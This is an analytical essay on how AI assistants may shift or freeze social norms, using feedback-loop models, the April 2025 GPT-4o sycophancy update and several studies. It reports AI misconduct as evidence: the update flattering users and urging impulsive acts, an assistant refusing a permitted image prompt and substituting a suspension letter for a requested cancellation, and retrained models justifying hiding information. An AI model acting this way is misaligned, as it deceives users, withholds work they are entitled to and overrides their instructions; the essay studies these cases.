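Before each round of use, the developer trains the model on people's current norm. The training adds a constant bias *b*, perhaps because raters prefer conciliatory replies, so that

m = n + b.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 5 points. The first model learns h + 5, and people move a fifth of the way from h toward it, to h + 1. The next model learns h + 6, and people move to a fifth of the way from h to that, or h + 1.2. Each step is a fifth as large as the one before, so the total shift approaches ab/(1 − a), or 1.25 points.

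This version assumes that in every round people give weight 1 − a to the original norm, which they might know from books or from people who don't use assistants. If they have no access to the original norm, each round starts from the norm the last one produced. Then *h* in the first formula becomes the previous *n*, and the norm moves by ab every time.

| Rounds of training | Shift with an anchor, a = 0.2 | Shift with an anchor, a = 0.5 | Shift without an anchor, a = 0.2 |
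|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 4.38 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 10 |
| In the long run | 1.25 | 5 | No limit except the end of the scale |

With an anchor and weak influence, retraining adds only a quarter of a point to the shift. The norm would have moved by 1 point even if the developer had never retrained the first model. Without an anchor, retraining determines whether the norm stops moving. People would gradually approach a model that stayed the same and stop 5 points from where they began, but a retrained model is always a little ahead of them, so they keep moving.

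Real populations probably lie in between. Children learn manners largely from adults whose own manners have already changed, but they also pick up older manners from old novels and their grandparents. Suppose the original norm makes up a tenth of people's starting point in each round and the last round's norm makes up the rest. With *a* at 0.2, the loop settles at 12.5 points, ten times as far from the original norm as with a full anchor. The fifth premise therefore depends less on how strongly people follow assistants than on whether they still learn the norm from other sources.

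The anchor also determines whether the change is reversible. If the developer removed the bias after the first loop had settled, one more round would reduce the shift from 1.25 points to 0.25. Without an anchor, removing the bias would leave the norm where it was.

Influence can also be negative. *Technohybridism* mentions that "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints after the word became known as typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta think this happened because authors changed how they select and edit the model's output. If people also steered away from assistants' answers on apologies, with *a* at −0.2, the norm would first move 1 point away from the model, and the loop would settle 0.83 points away.

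Hardt studies a loop of the same form, in which each round produces αf\* + βf. Here f\* is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, *f* is the current model, and α and β are their respective strengths. He concludes that if clicks on a platform depend 90 percent on how prominently it displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality, a repeatedly retrained model will still end up ranking items by quality. Likewise, if *b* were zero in the example, the norm would return to *h* for any *a* between 0 and 1, however large the influence.

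A constant bias spoils this because it is present in every round and so counts as part of the stable signal. With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 5, the anchored loop still settles, but 45 points away. Hardt adds that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute values. People might keep rating an apology above silence while their ratings of both rose or fell, and the absolute rating determines whether silence is acceptable. When β is 1, which corresponds to the version without an anchor, there is no stable point.

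### Why a good match proves little

A developer who tests how closely each new model matches current norms, for example with the ratings that Krupka and Weber collect, could still miss drift. In the illustration, every newly trained model is 5 points from the norm, so the test gives the same result in the first round and the fiftieth, whether the norm has moved by 1.25 points or by 50. If the bias were only half a point, every model would match the norm very closely, but without an anchor the norm would still move by a point every ten rounds.

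The test could even mislead in the developer's favor. After the first model's release, people move 1 point toward it, so the gap falls from 5 points to 4. The model appears to have improved, but only its users have changed. Perdomo similarly points out that somebody who saw only the outcomes could conclude that a forecaster was very good at predicting events and had no influence on them.

Drift would show up in repeated measurements of the norm, or in a comparison with people whom assistants hardly affect. Hardt offers another method, which compares successive models. In the anchored example with *a* at 0.2, the first three models express h + 5, h + 6 and h + 6.2. The changes between them are 1 and 0.2, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.2, the strength of the feedback. The developer already knows from the match test that *b* is 5, and can now calculate *h*. Without an anchor, successive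 changes are equal, so the ratio is 1, which would be a warning that nothing is holding the norm in place.

This calculation requires the feedback, the bias and the original norm to stay constant from one model to the next. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if conditions change between models. Developers alter their training methods with each model, and norms also change for reasons unrelated to the models, so three models would not be enough to isolate the feedback.

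### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings changing an assistant's behavior comes from OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

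In that statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published on May 2, describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, so it involved three of the four channels. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

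The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare reactions. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

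By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode shows that written instructions can change a model's behavior much faster than other channels can. OpenAI could soften the behavior within hours, but producing it had taken a new round of training.

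This case supports only part of the fifth premise. It shows that users' approval can alter a default for hundreds of millions of people, in a direction that the developer's written principles discouraged, but not that assistants had first changed what those users approved of. People liked agreement long before chatbots, and the update lasted only a few days, too short for a new norm to form and for the model to learn it. The explanation is also OpenAI's own early assessment, and nobody outside the company could separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Nobody seems to have traced a social norm through the whole loop yet.

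The favorable A/B tests have the same weakness as a test of how well a model matches current norms. They measured whether users liked the replies, and agreeable replies do well on that measure even though they can make people less willing to repair a quarrel. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should detect flattery that users enjoy at first and regret later. It would be less likely to detect a gradual change in what users consider a reasonable answer, because they would be judging the assistant by the standard it had helped to change.

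## What formal models predict about lock-in

Assistants could also keep a norm from changing. Suppose people in a town begin to find apologies for small slights tiresome. Each resident's assistant has recorded for two years that she values apologies, so it keeps recommending them, and she takes longer to change her mind than she would have alone. Lock-in is a state in which a population's values or beliefs can no longer adjust, or adjust much more slowly. Researchers have modeled two ways assistants might produce it. People may change late, or they may come to agree on something false and stop responding to later evidence.

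### An out-of-date picture of the user

The first model comes from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, whose rule for how a user's values change appeared earlier. V is again what the user values and M her assistant's picture of it, while E stands for the values that would serve her best in her present surroundings. Without the influence of other people and random variation, the equations are

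dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The first equation keeps two influences from the earlier rule. The assistant pulls her with strength α, and her surroundings pull her with strength w, which is her own rate of learning. In the second equation, the assistant updates M, its picture of her, at rate λ. Since the assistant learns only from how she has been, M is always a blend of her past states.

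Now let E move at a constant speed *v*, for example because the town cares a little less about apologies every month. After a while all three quantities move at that speed, with the user behind her surroundings and the assistant behind the user. The assistant keeps pace only if λ times its distance from the user equals *v*, so it trails her by v/λ. Its picture therefore pulls her back with a force of αv/λ. To advance at speed *v* against that pull, she has to be far enough behind for her surroundings to pull her forward with a force of v + αv/λ. Dividing by w gives her lag:

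E − V = v(α + λ) / (λw).

The table uses the paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and holds the default change constant at 0.002 per step. The last two columns show results from the same equations for a single sudden change in E.

| Influence of the assistant (α) | Steady lag | Lag in steps | Steps to close half the gap after a shock | Steps to close nine-tenths of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
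| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 | 46 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.08 | 40 | 25 | 98 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 100 | 66 | 240 |

The default assistant doubles the lag, and one with four times the influence (α = 0.4) multiplies it by five. The lag depends on the ratio of the assistant's influence, α, to its updating speed, λ, so if the more influential assistant also updated four times as fast, the lag would fall back to 0.08. Even an assistant that updated instantly could only reduce the lag to 0.04, the figure for a user without AI influence, so no assistant in this model can help its user adapt faster than she would alone. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that any fixed positive α increases the pair's total error.

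The formula assumes that change has a constant direction. In the simulations, however, gradual change is a random walk, with each step of 0.002 in a new direction, so the target doesn't get far. Without social influence and random exploration, the equations give a user's typical distance from the target as only about 0.006 without AI influence, 0.009 with the default and 0.014 with α at 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues describe the constant case as a lower bound on the error, but this holds only if the random steps are added to a steady trend. Assistants still slow people down when the target wanders, but much less than when it moves in a constant direction.

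### Recovery after a shock

Norms sometimes have to change quickly, as when an epidemic makes handshakes dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant, and suddenly moved the best values by 0.8 units on scales that run from −1 to 1. They counted the steps until the population regained 90 percent of its former utility, a measure of how well people's values suit their surroundings. Recovery took longer the larger α was, meaning the more influence the assistant had. It became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, so that an influential assistant also had an outdated picture of its user.

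A more extreme shock, of 1.5 units, came at step 30 of a 150-step run. A population with α at 0.1 suffered badly and then recovered quickly. One with α at 0.5 remained poorly adapted, and the researchers describe it as trapped. That word is too strong, since they also prove that the effect of every shock eventually fades. With the default learning rates, the equations imply that by the end of the run, 120 steps after the shock, users with α at 0.5 would still have 37 percent of the gap to close, compared with 6 percent for those with α at 0.1. They would have recovered in a longer run. Lock-in in this model means slow recovery, which can still do serious harm if the next shock comes before people have recovered from the last.

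### Why the user doesn't notice

A user might be expected to drop an assistant that holds her back. In the model, the probability that she uses it depends on how well its picture fits her:

P = exp(−γ(V − M)²), with γ = 5 by default.

This formula leaves out her surroundings. With α at 0.4, she is 0.20 behind her surroundings and her assistant is 0.22 behind them. Because she and the assistant are only 0.02 apart, she uses it 99.8 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap. A resident whose assistant agrees with her about apologies has no reason to suspect that they are both out of date.

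The assistant also acts for her, based on its own, older picture. Under the default settings, this does her little harm. On a scale where perfect adaptation scores 1, the pair scores about 0.99 when the assistant has no influence on her values, 0.98 when α is 0.1, and 0.91 when α is 0.4.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models sycophancy as a number *s* between 0 and 1 that hides part of the mismatch from the user, so that γ becomes γ(1 − *s*). If an assistant's picture of social norms is 0.5 units out of date, a user would use an honest assistant 29 percent of the time and a sycophantic one (*s* = 0.8) 78 percent of the time. In the model, sycophancy therefore makes the trust trap harder to escape.

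However, use has no effect on values in the equations the researchers solve. They hold α constant, so an assistant influences a user who has given it up as much as one who consults it hourly. The trust trap and sycophancy therefore worsen a user's results on the tasks she delegates, but they don't change how far her values lag. In the general formula given earlier, influence can grow with use, so a user could free herself by leaving. Sycophancy would then do more damage because it would keep her from leaving.

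### How groups lose their differences

The collective results concern a population whose groups live in different conditions. Suppose frequent apologies suit one community best, at +1 on a scale, and few apologies suit another, at −1. Each community learns from its own conditions with strength w and is drawn toward the other by social contact with strength w_soc. They settle at

± w / (w + 2w_soc),

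which gives ±0.33 when both strengths have their default value of 0.05. As contact grows, the two communities approach the midpoint, which suits neither. The researchers call this normative mode collapse.

The formula does not include α, the strength of personal assistants. When conditions are stable, each assistant's picture of its user eventually matches the user, and the assistant then stops influencing them. These assistants therefore have no lasting effect on the differences between groups. Tomašev and colleagues find a lasting effect only in an extension, where the developer also trains every assistant toward one fixed set of values. This training keeps the assistant's picture from ever fully matching the user. The figures below come from setting those values to 0 and giving them the same weight as λ.

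| What draws the communities together | Where they settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ±1 |
| Social contact at its default strength | ±0.33 |
| The developer's values, with α = 0.1 | ±0.50 |
| The developer's values, with α = 0.4 | ±0.20 |
| Social contact and the developer's values, with α = 0.1 | ±0.25 |

With the default α, ordinary contact between people removes more of the difference than the developer's values do. The developer's values would still influence communities that have no contact with each other. Another extension produces a similar result without any central values. If assistants learn from each other's output faster than they learn from their users, the assistants of two people who have never met become alike and stop matching their users.

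People can also choose whom they interact with. In simulations with ten groups, users' values merged into a single cluster when their contacts were assigned at random. The groups stayed distinct when each user reconnected every ten steps to the ten people most like her, but this preserved variety only by having people avoid those who differed from them.

### What the model takes for granted

Tomašev and colleagues chose α, λ and w to explore how such a system behaves, and nobody has measured them for real users, so these figures are not forecasts. A step also doesn't correspond to any set length of time. The 20 extra steps of lag under the default settings would be 20 days if a step were a day, or 20 months if it were a month.

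*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) offers the nearest evidence that an assistant's old picture of its user matters when the user changes direction. Yang collected 118 public reports, including one of an assistant that refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. In an experiment with 360 people, the assistant gave some participants a letter requesting a suspension instead of the cancellation they were supposed to request. Of those participants, 75 percent sent the letter, and eleven of the senders later said they had wanted to cancel. Assistants that openly resisted made people less likely to send anything, but what people did send followed the instruction.

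These findings suggest that assistants carry out individual requests less faithfully than the model assumes. The findings provide little evidence about α, because Yang measured what people did with a letter on one occasion, and a person can send the wrong letter without their values changing.

A deeper limitation is that the basic model treats E as external, so the best values change at the same speed whether or not anyone has an assistant. Assistants can delay people's adoption of those values but can't affect which values are best, so the model leaves out any feedback from assistants to the best values. The model also assumes that the change is for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people when their surroundings change for the worse, for example when a society begins to give up human rights protections.

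One extension loosens the first restriction by letting institutions follow public opinion. If κ is the rate at which they do so, the speed of change in the surroundings falls from *v* to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

With κ at 0.05, institutions that wait for public opinion halve the speed of change even without AI influence. The default assistants reduce it to a third, and assistants with α at 0.4 reduce it to a sixth. The researchers call this double stagnation, because people and institutions wait for each other. Norms still move toward the same endpoint. That endpoint would be different if institutions followed opinion, no outside change occurred and the developer also trained all assistants toward its own values, a combination the paper doesn't examine. People and institutions would then both end up at the developer's values, even if the pull toward them were weak, because nothing else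 would hold them in place.

### A population that convinces itself

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the cycle in which models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

Their formal model has *n* people and one assistant, all trying to estimate a fixed number, such as the share of residents who would resent a missing apology. At each step everyone makes a new, imperfect observation. People also tell the assistant what they believe and how confident they are, and the assistant pools these reports and tells everyone the result. The people don't talk to each other.

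When a resident hears the pooled estimate, she treats it as independent evidence, although it already includes her own report from the previous round. She becomes more confident and reports that greater confidence, which the assistant counts again. Let τ_A be the share of each person's stated confidence that the assistant accepts, and τ_H the share of the assistant's stated confidence that each person accepts. With n people, each round from the people to the assistant and back multiplies the confidence in circulation by n·τ_A·τ_H. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if this product is at most 1 and fail to do so if it is larger.

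With 100 people, the limit is reached when each side accepts a tenth of the other's stated confidence. If the product is 1.1, the circulating confidence grows about 14,000-fold over 100 round trips, while a person's own evidence grows only in proportion to the number of observations. Each new observation soon counts for almost nothing, and the group keeps whatever estimate its early observations happened to give. All 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1 settled on a false value, while all the runs at 0.9 approached the true one.

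The theorem allows a locked-in estimate to be nearly right, since "false" means only that the estimate doesn't converge exactly on the truth. A large group's early estimate may be quite close, because pooling averages out individual mistakes. If the true share of residents who mind is 60 percent, a town that locks in at 59 has lost very little. The loss would become serious if the true share later fell to 20 percent, because nobody could learn of the change, but in the model the true share is fixed.

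The threshold also depends on how the assistant combines reports. In the model, it adds up people's confidence, so a thousand people with faint impressions can make it very confident. If it averaged their confidence instead, τ_A would be 1/n and the condition for lock-in would reduce to τ_H > 1, meaning people would have to trust the assistant's judgment more than their own. Qiu and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, saying the condition need not hold for very large groups because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. The prediction for real populations depends on whether training a language model on a million people's words works more like adding or averaging, which is an empirical question.

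### One hundred copies of a small model

To simulate the process in words rather than numbers, Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people discuss four disputed claims from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. One claim was that the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played every person, as well as an authority that saw the group's opinions and advised each person in turn. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds on the Ginsburg claim, opinions that had started in two camps had gathered around 0.9. On all four claims, the group ended near one extreme or the other.

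The instructions partly explain this. They told each simulated person that the authority had expertise, and they required an unambiguous stance and ruled out answering that the issue was complex, which made it hard to settle on a middle position. The discussion also included no new facts, so the simulation couldn't show whether the group had stopped responding to evidence, which is what distinguishes lock-in from agreement.

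The authority may also have had its own bias. In three published exchanges, it defended Ginsburg's decision each time, even to a person who had just blamed her pride. If GPT-4.1-Nano tends to give that answer, 100 copies of it would converge without any feedback. Repeating the simulation with an authority that can't see the group's opinions would separate the two explanations.

### Falling diversity in chat logs

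Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over about a year. They removed repetitive messages that probably came from software, had a language model list the concepts in the rest, and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree that groups related ideas. Their main analysis covers the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

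They measured diversity by drawing pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest branch that contains both. The smaller these branches tend to be, the more similar the topics people are writing about.

The researchers expected diversity to fall over time, and its trend to turn downward whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model. The second prediction matters more because most other influences on what people write change gradually, so they shouldn't change the trend suddenly on the day of a switch.

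| What they tested | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Bend at the three switches to a newer version | Downward each time |
| The same people before and after switches, most active 1 percent | Downward, but possibly by chance (p = 0.07) |

Other measures of diversity showed broadly similar bends for two of the three switches and mixed results for the third. When the researchers compared the most active users with themselves over time, all six measures declined, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers describe the findings as "partially supporting" their hypothesis and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

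Something does seem to have happened when versions changed, but it is much less clear that the feedback loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in what it can do as well as in what it has learned from people, and a model that is better at some tasks will attract people who want those tasks done. The release itself could bring in new users overnight, and the method assumes that no such sudden change occurs. Comparing the same people over time deals with that problem, but the evidence from that comparison is the weakest.

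The dates in the names of one new version and the version it replaced are also less than three months apart. That leaves little time for users to change their beliefs and write them down, and for a developer to train the next model on the result. A bend could equally occur because a new version steers conversations differently than the old one did, starting on its first day, without having learned anything from the old version's users.

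The logs show which topics people wrote about, so a diversity score based on them doesn't measure how much people's beliefs differ. A resident who asks ten questions about apologies contributes a narrow set of concepts, whatever her opinion. A town whose residents all agree about abortion, taxes and God could still score as diverse because they wrote about all three. The logs also date from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before assistants with long memories became common, so they contain little of the personal anchoring that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes.

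### Delay or shared error

The two models differ mainly in how much weight a person's own experience has. In the first, what she learns from her surroundings always has the same weight, w. Each new experience moves her a little, so she eventually adjusts to her surroundings, however strong the assistant's influence. In the second, experience loses weight as confidence grows, until it has almost none.

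A norm should behave more like the first model when people visibly react to violations. If people in an office no longer want apologies, a man who keeps making them will see his colleagues look embarrassed, whatever his assistant has noted about him. Delay is also the more likely result when each assistant mainly reflects its own user. The second model fits norms that people know by hearsay, such as what other couples do after a quarrel, if everyone asks the same assistant and it learned the answer from them. Even then, the number in the model is fixed, while a false belief about what people think of a missing apology can become true once enough people act on it.

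An extension of the first model shows how one outcome can turn into the other. Tomašev and colleagues let a share φ of what the user learns about her surroundings come through her assistant, which replaces that evidence with its own picture of her. Under the default settings, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18 when φ is 0.5 and to 0.98 when φ is 0.9. The lag grows without limit as φ approaches 1, so how long lock-in lasts depends on how much people still find out for themselves.

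The models also seem to support opposite designs. In the first, an assistant does least harm if it updates quickly, but in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that fast updating can be a problem. In their model, each person starts with one independent impression of a fixed fact. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI system that pools everyone's beliefs. Some ways of weighting people's beliefs in that pool improve the final consensus across the full range of societies they consider, but only if the system updates slowly enough.

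Their equations suggest that updating slowly helps because the system retains the average of people's first impressions, formed before they influenced each other. That average is the best evidence anyone in the model will have, and a system that updates quickly replaces it with beliefs it has helped shape. Old information is valuable here because the fact being estimated doesn't change, whereas in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* it is harmful because the norms do change. An assistant that advises on apologies both influences the beliefs it learns from and has to keep up with changing norms, so text from before assistants existed is only a partial remedy for drift.

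Acemoglu and colleagues also find that systems that each draw on one community or topic improve learning in every case they consider, even with fast updates, because a mistake in one system doesn't spread to the rest. Replacing them with a single system for everyone makes learning worse on at least one topic.

Long-term records could show which kind of lock-in is happening, if either is. If assistants delay changes in belief, heavy users' answers should stay closer than light users' to the ones they gave a year or two before. If assistants lead people to converge on a shared belief, heavy users' answers should resemble one another, even among people who began with opposite views. Repeated surveys like those in the office experiment proposed earlier would provide such records, as long as the true answers to some questions changed during the study.

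## When norm change is wrong and what design can do

A change in norms is not wrong just because assistants caused it. Norms changed long before assistants existed, and some of the changes were improvements. For example, Leibo and colleagues point out that smoking in public became less acceptable partly because people began to frown on it.

Assistants could change norms through defaults that developers didn't announce and users didn't request. If assistants declined by default to write jokes about illness, and left such jokes out of the speeches and newsletters they drafted, a country where people used to laugh at a colleague's tremor might have a norm against ridiculing the ill ten years later. If assistants also left apologies out of the messages they drafted, hardly anyone might expect an apology after a quarrel by then.

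Many people would welcome the norm against ridicule and regret the loss of apologies, although the assistants worked the same way in both cases. A change might be objectionable because it turns out badly, bypasses people's reasoning, happens without anyone's consent, makes communities alike, or is hard to undo.

### Judging by the outcome

The simplest explanation is that ill people now suffer less humiliation, while people who quarrel no longer make up. But the loss of apologies may not be all bad, since junior staff may be glad to stop if they used to do most of the apologizing.

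How people judge a norm change also depends on whether they judge it before or after it happens. Suppose 90 percent of people value apologies before the change and only 10 percent do afterwards. Most would have called the change a loss beforehand, but most will later call it harmless. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system influences the values people later use to judge it.

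*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* mentions the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. To apply this to a whole society, people would first have to agree on the weights. If future values counted for a lot, a developer could justify almost any change in values by making sure it succeeded.

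A stricter version accepts a change only if it leaves nobody worse off. Leibo and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks elected governments may deliberately change norms, as in campaigns against smoking, but only when they aim for a change without losers. Taken literally, this condition would rule out even the norm against ridicule, because people who enjoyed the jokes lose something. One can reply that they had no right to that enjoyment, but that is a moral judgment rather than a count of winners and losers.

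### Judging by the method

The loss of apologies may be objectionable because of how it came about. People sent drafts that contained no apology, rather than considering the case for apologizing and rejecting it. But by this standard, the norm against ridicule is equally objectionable, since it also spread through omissions, and the loss of apologies would be acceptable if assistants had openly argued against apologizing and convinced their users.

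Ordinary norm change would often fail this test too. Children copy adults' manners long before they can assess them, and adults follow most norms automatically. Leibo and colleagues add that people reason rather badly about explicit rules and tend to err in their own favor, so it may be fortunate that social stability doesn't depend much on such reasoning.

A narrower test is whether people would keep a norm after learning how they acquired it. Someone who discovers that her assistant has been leaving out jokes about illness might well be grateful. But the autocomplete experiments suggest that the test is hard to apply. Scientific American reports that participants' opinions stayed shifted even after they learned of the bias. They may have agreed with their new opinions on reflection or been unable to give them up, and their survey answers would look the same either way.

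Nobody consented to either change. A man who asks an assistant for help with a message agrees only to receive a draft, and his colleagues, who may not use an assistant, haven't agreed to anything. Yet norm change can't require everyone's consent. Leibo and colleagues give the example of Rosa Parks, who deliberately broke a norm of racial segregation to weaken support for it. She did not need the consent of the people who supported segregation.

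Power explains part of the difference between Parks and a developer. She acted in public and at her own risk, and she needed many others to join her to change anything. A developer can change what millions of people write without persuading any of them. Leibo and colleagues therefore ask whether the actions of large and powerful organizations are legitimate, meaning that less powerful people regard them as appropriate. Legitimacy is a weaker requirement than consent, since people who lose a vote can still accept the voting system. An unannounced default does poorly even by this measure, because people can't accept a procedure they don't know about.

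### Variety and the chance to go back

If the same assistants serve every community, norms may become alike everywhere. Whether this is a loss depends on whether communities have reason to differ. In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Eᵢ is the value of a norm that suits group *i* best. If every group ends up at the average Ē, the mean squared misfit is

(1/N) Σ (Ē − Eᵢ)²,

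which is the variance of the groups' best values.

In the earlier example, the best norms of apology for two communities are at +1 and −1, so the misfit is 1 if both end up at 0. If a norm against ridicule suits every community equally well, the variance in best norms is 0 and uniformity creates no misfit. This standard distinguishes the two changes, but using it requires knowing what suits each community. Variety helps people who don't know this, because it lets them compare communities. For example, people in a town that has given up apologies can see how quarrels end in a town that hasn't.

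Both changes might be hard to reverse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that norms often gain momentum as they spread, and that some last a very long time even when they serve people badly. Anyone who tries to bring apologies back has to apologize first and may get nothing in return. The norm against ridicule could become just as firmly established, which people who are ill would welcome.

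Permanence makes mistakes more harmful, though it isn't a fault in itself. Suppose a change has an 80 percent chance of improving life by one unit a year and a 20 percent chance of making it worse by one. Over 20 years, the expected gain is 12 units if the result is permanent, and 15.6 if people can undo a bad result after two years. If the bad result instead makes life worse by five units a year, permanence leads to an expected loss of 4 units, while being able to undo it leads to an expected gain of 14.

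People seem to react differently to the two changes mostly because the outcomes differ. The other standards matter more when people are unsure or divided about the outcome. Hardly anyone who thinks about ill people's interests would want the ridicule back, so a hidden default seems a minor fault in that case. Reasonable people disagree about apologies, so it matters more whether they had a chance to discuss the change and can still reverse it.

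### Should assistants only follow?

One response to this uncertainty is that assistants should adopt the norms their users' communities already have and change only when those norms change. The argument is that a community's members should settle its norms through their own disputes and examples. A developer is usually an outsider with a lot of influence and no mandate, so on this view its assistants should not promote norms that the community doesn't have.

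Leibo and colleagues support part of this argument. They say AI systems will have to follow norms as they change, and they worry that aligning AI with one set of values may impose one group's values on others. But they don't rule out assistants that correct people.

The norm against ridicule is a difficult case for the argument. In an office where people make fun of a colleague's tremor, an assistant that only followed the office's norms would write the jokes. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms need not be fair or efficient. And if the assistant learned norms from the office's messages, the colleague's objections would make up little of what it learned from.

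Assistants that follow existing norms can also keep those norms from changing. Yasseri and colleagues note that AI systems may reinforce existing norms by consistently rewarding certain behavior. If a woman wants to object to the jokes and her assistant tones down her message to suit the office, her colleagues never find out how strongly she feels. Assistants with an outdated picture of their users could slow change further, as the lag in the earlier model illustrates.

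It is also unclear how an assistant should follow the norms of a divided community. If 55 percent of a town expects an apology and the assistant always drafts one, a narrow majority's expectation becomes nearly universal practice. Leibo and colleagues describe two alternatives from research on "pluralistic" AI. An assistant could present a range of acceptable views, but the user would have to choose every time. Or its answers could vary in proportion to people's views, so that 55 percent of drafts contained an apology. That would preserve the town's variety but leave it to chance who apologizes to whom.

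Every default favors something, even one meant to be neutral. Leibo and colleagues think neutrality among all interest groups is probably impossible even on questions of fact, so developers can only look for compromises that a limited number of groups accept. An assistant may also end up following norms it helped create. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* suggests that widespread use could make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. An assistant that followed this new norm would then act more independently.

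Defenders can reply that following is at least less presumptuous than leading. Either way, a developer has to be right about what people think, which researchers can check with surveys and coordination games. Leading also requires the developer to be right about what people ought to think, which surveys can't settle.

This is a good reason in most cases, but it doesn't justify an absolute rule. It is persuasive for apologies, where communities can reasonably differ and both parties to a quarrel know what it is like to be owed one. Ridicule is a less persuasive case because the jokes hurt people other than those who enjoy them. An assistant could also decline to write the joke without lecturing the user, who could still write it himself.

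### Five designs and the norms they favor

Researchers have proposed several changes to assistants, or to how people use them, that might help, though each would encourage norms of its own. They mostly argued for the proposals below and tested only one, the adaptive assistant, in a simulation.

| Proposal | Norm it would itself promote | Tested or argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Communities tune their own assistants | A group's active members set its standards | Argued for, with tests of related methods |
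| Assistants mildly disapprove of users | Machines may correct people | Argued for, with related experiments on disapproving replies |
| Courteous assistants set limits | People should be civil, as the developer understands civility | Argued for |
| Assistants adapt to changing values | People should keep up with their surroundings | Simulated |
| Users learn to notice drift | People should monitor their own judgment | Argued for, while simpler warnings failed in experiments |

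### Assistants that communities tune themselves

Leibo and colleagues propose that a provider supply a general model with basic ethical, legal and safety protections. Communities and app developers would then adapt copies of it through written rules, further training on small sets of examples, and members' feedback. A web forum's assistant might also learn from records of why moderators banned people. This would help preserve variety and give people more say than they have over one central default.

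It would also give influence to whoever does the correcting. Everyone in a community benefits from a well-trained assistant, even if they never correct it, so most people have a reason to leave the work to others. The assistant may then learn the manners of the forum's most persistent members. Leibo and colleagues hope that dissatisfied people will move to communities that suit them better, but acknowledge that leaving can be too hard when members have close ties. The colleague with the tremor, for example, can't easily change offices to escape the jokes.

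A community that enjoys such jokes could also train its assistant to write them. Leibo and colleagues go further and consider an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say there is no single answer to whether the provider should prevent such uses.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a test of a related method, in which Huang and colleagues gathered principles for a model through public deliberation. The resulting model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests such as mathematics. This suggests that public input can produce a usable assistant, but not that a small community would tune one fairly or that the community's norms would fare better if it did.

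*Follow the Norm* (2026) tests one of the risks by comparing ordinary models with models trained further on norm-breaking material. Both were given moral dilemmas, such as a conflict between a safety goal and a social norm. The ordinary models favored safety and openness, while the retrained ones justified hiding information as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences. Most communities would presumably choose better training material, so the experiment shows how tuning can go wrong but not how often it would.

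### Assistants that correct their users

Leibo and colleagues also consider letting assistants express mild disapproval. An assistant might explain how people usually phrase something, chide a user who asks how to bully a friend, or send the user a private downvote that nobody stores. They think people could learn norms this way, and imagine an artificial teacher that corrects disruptive children. Its designers would be responsible for making sure it did so in the right situations and not too harshly or too often. Today's assistants already do some of this when they refuse a request or challenge its premise, and even a plain refusal can feel like a reprimand.

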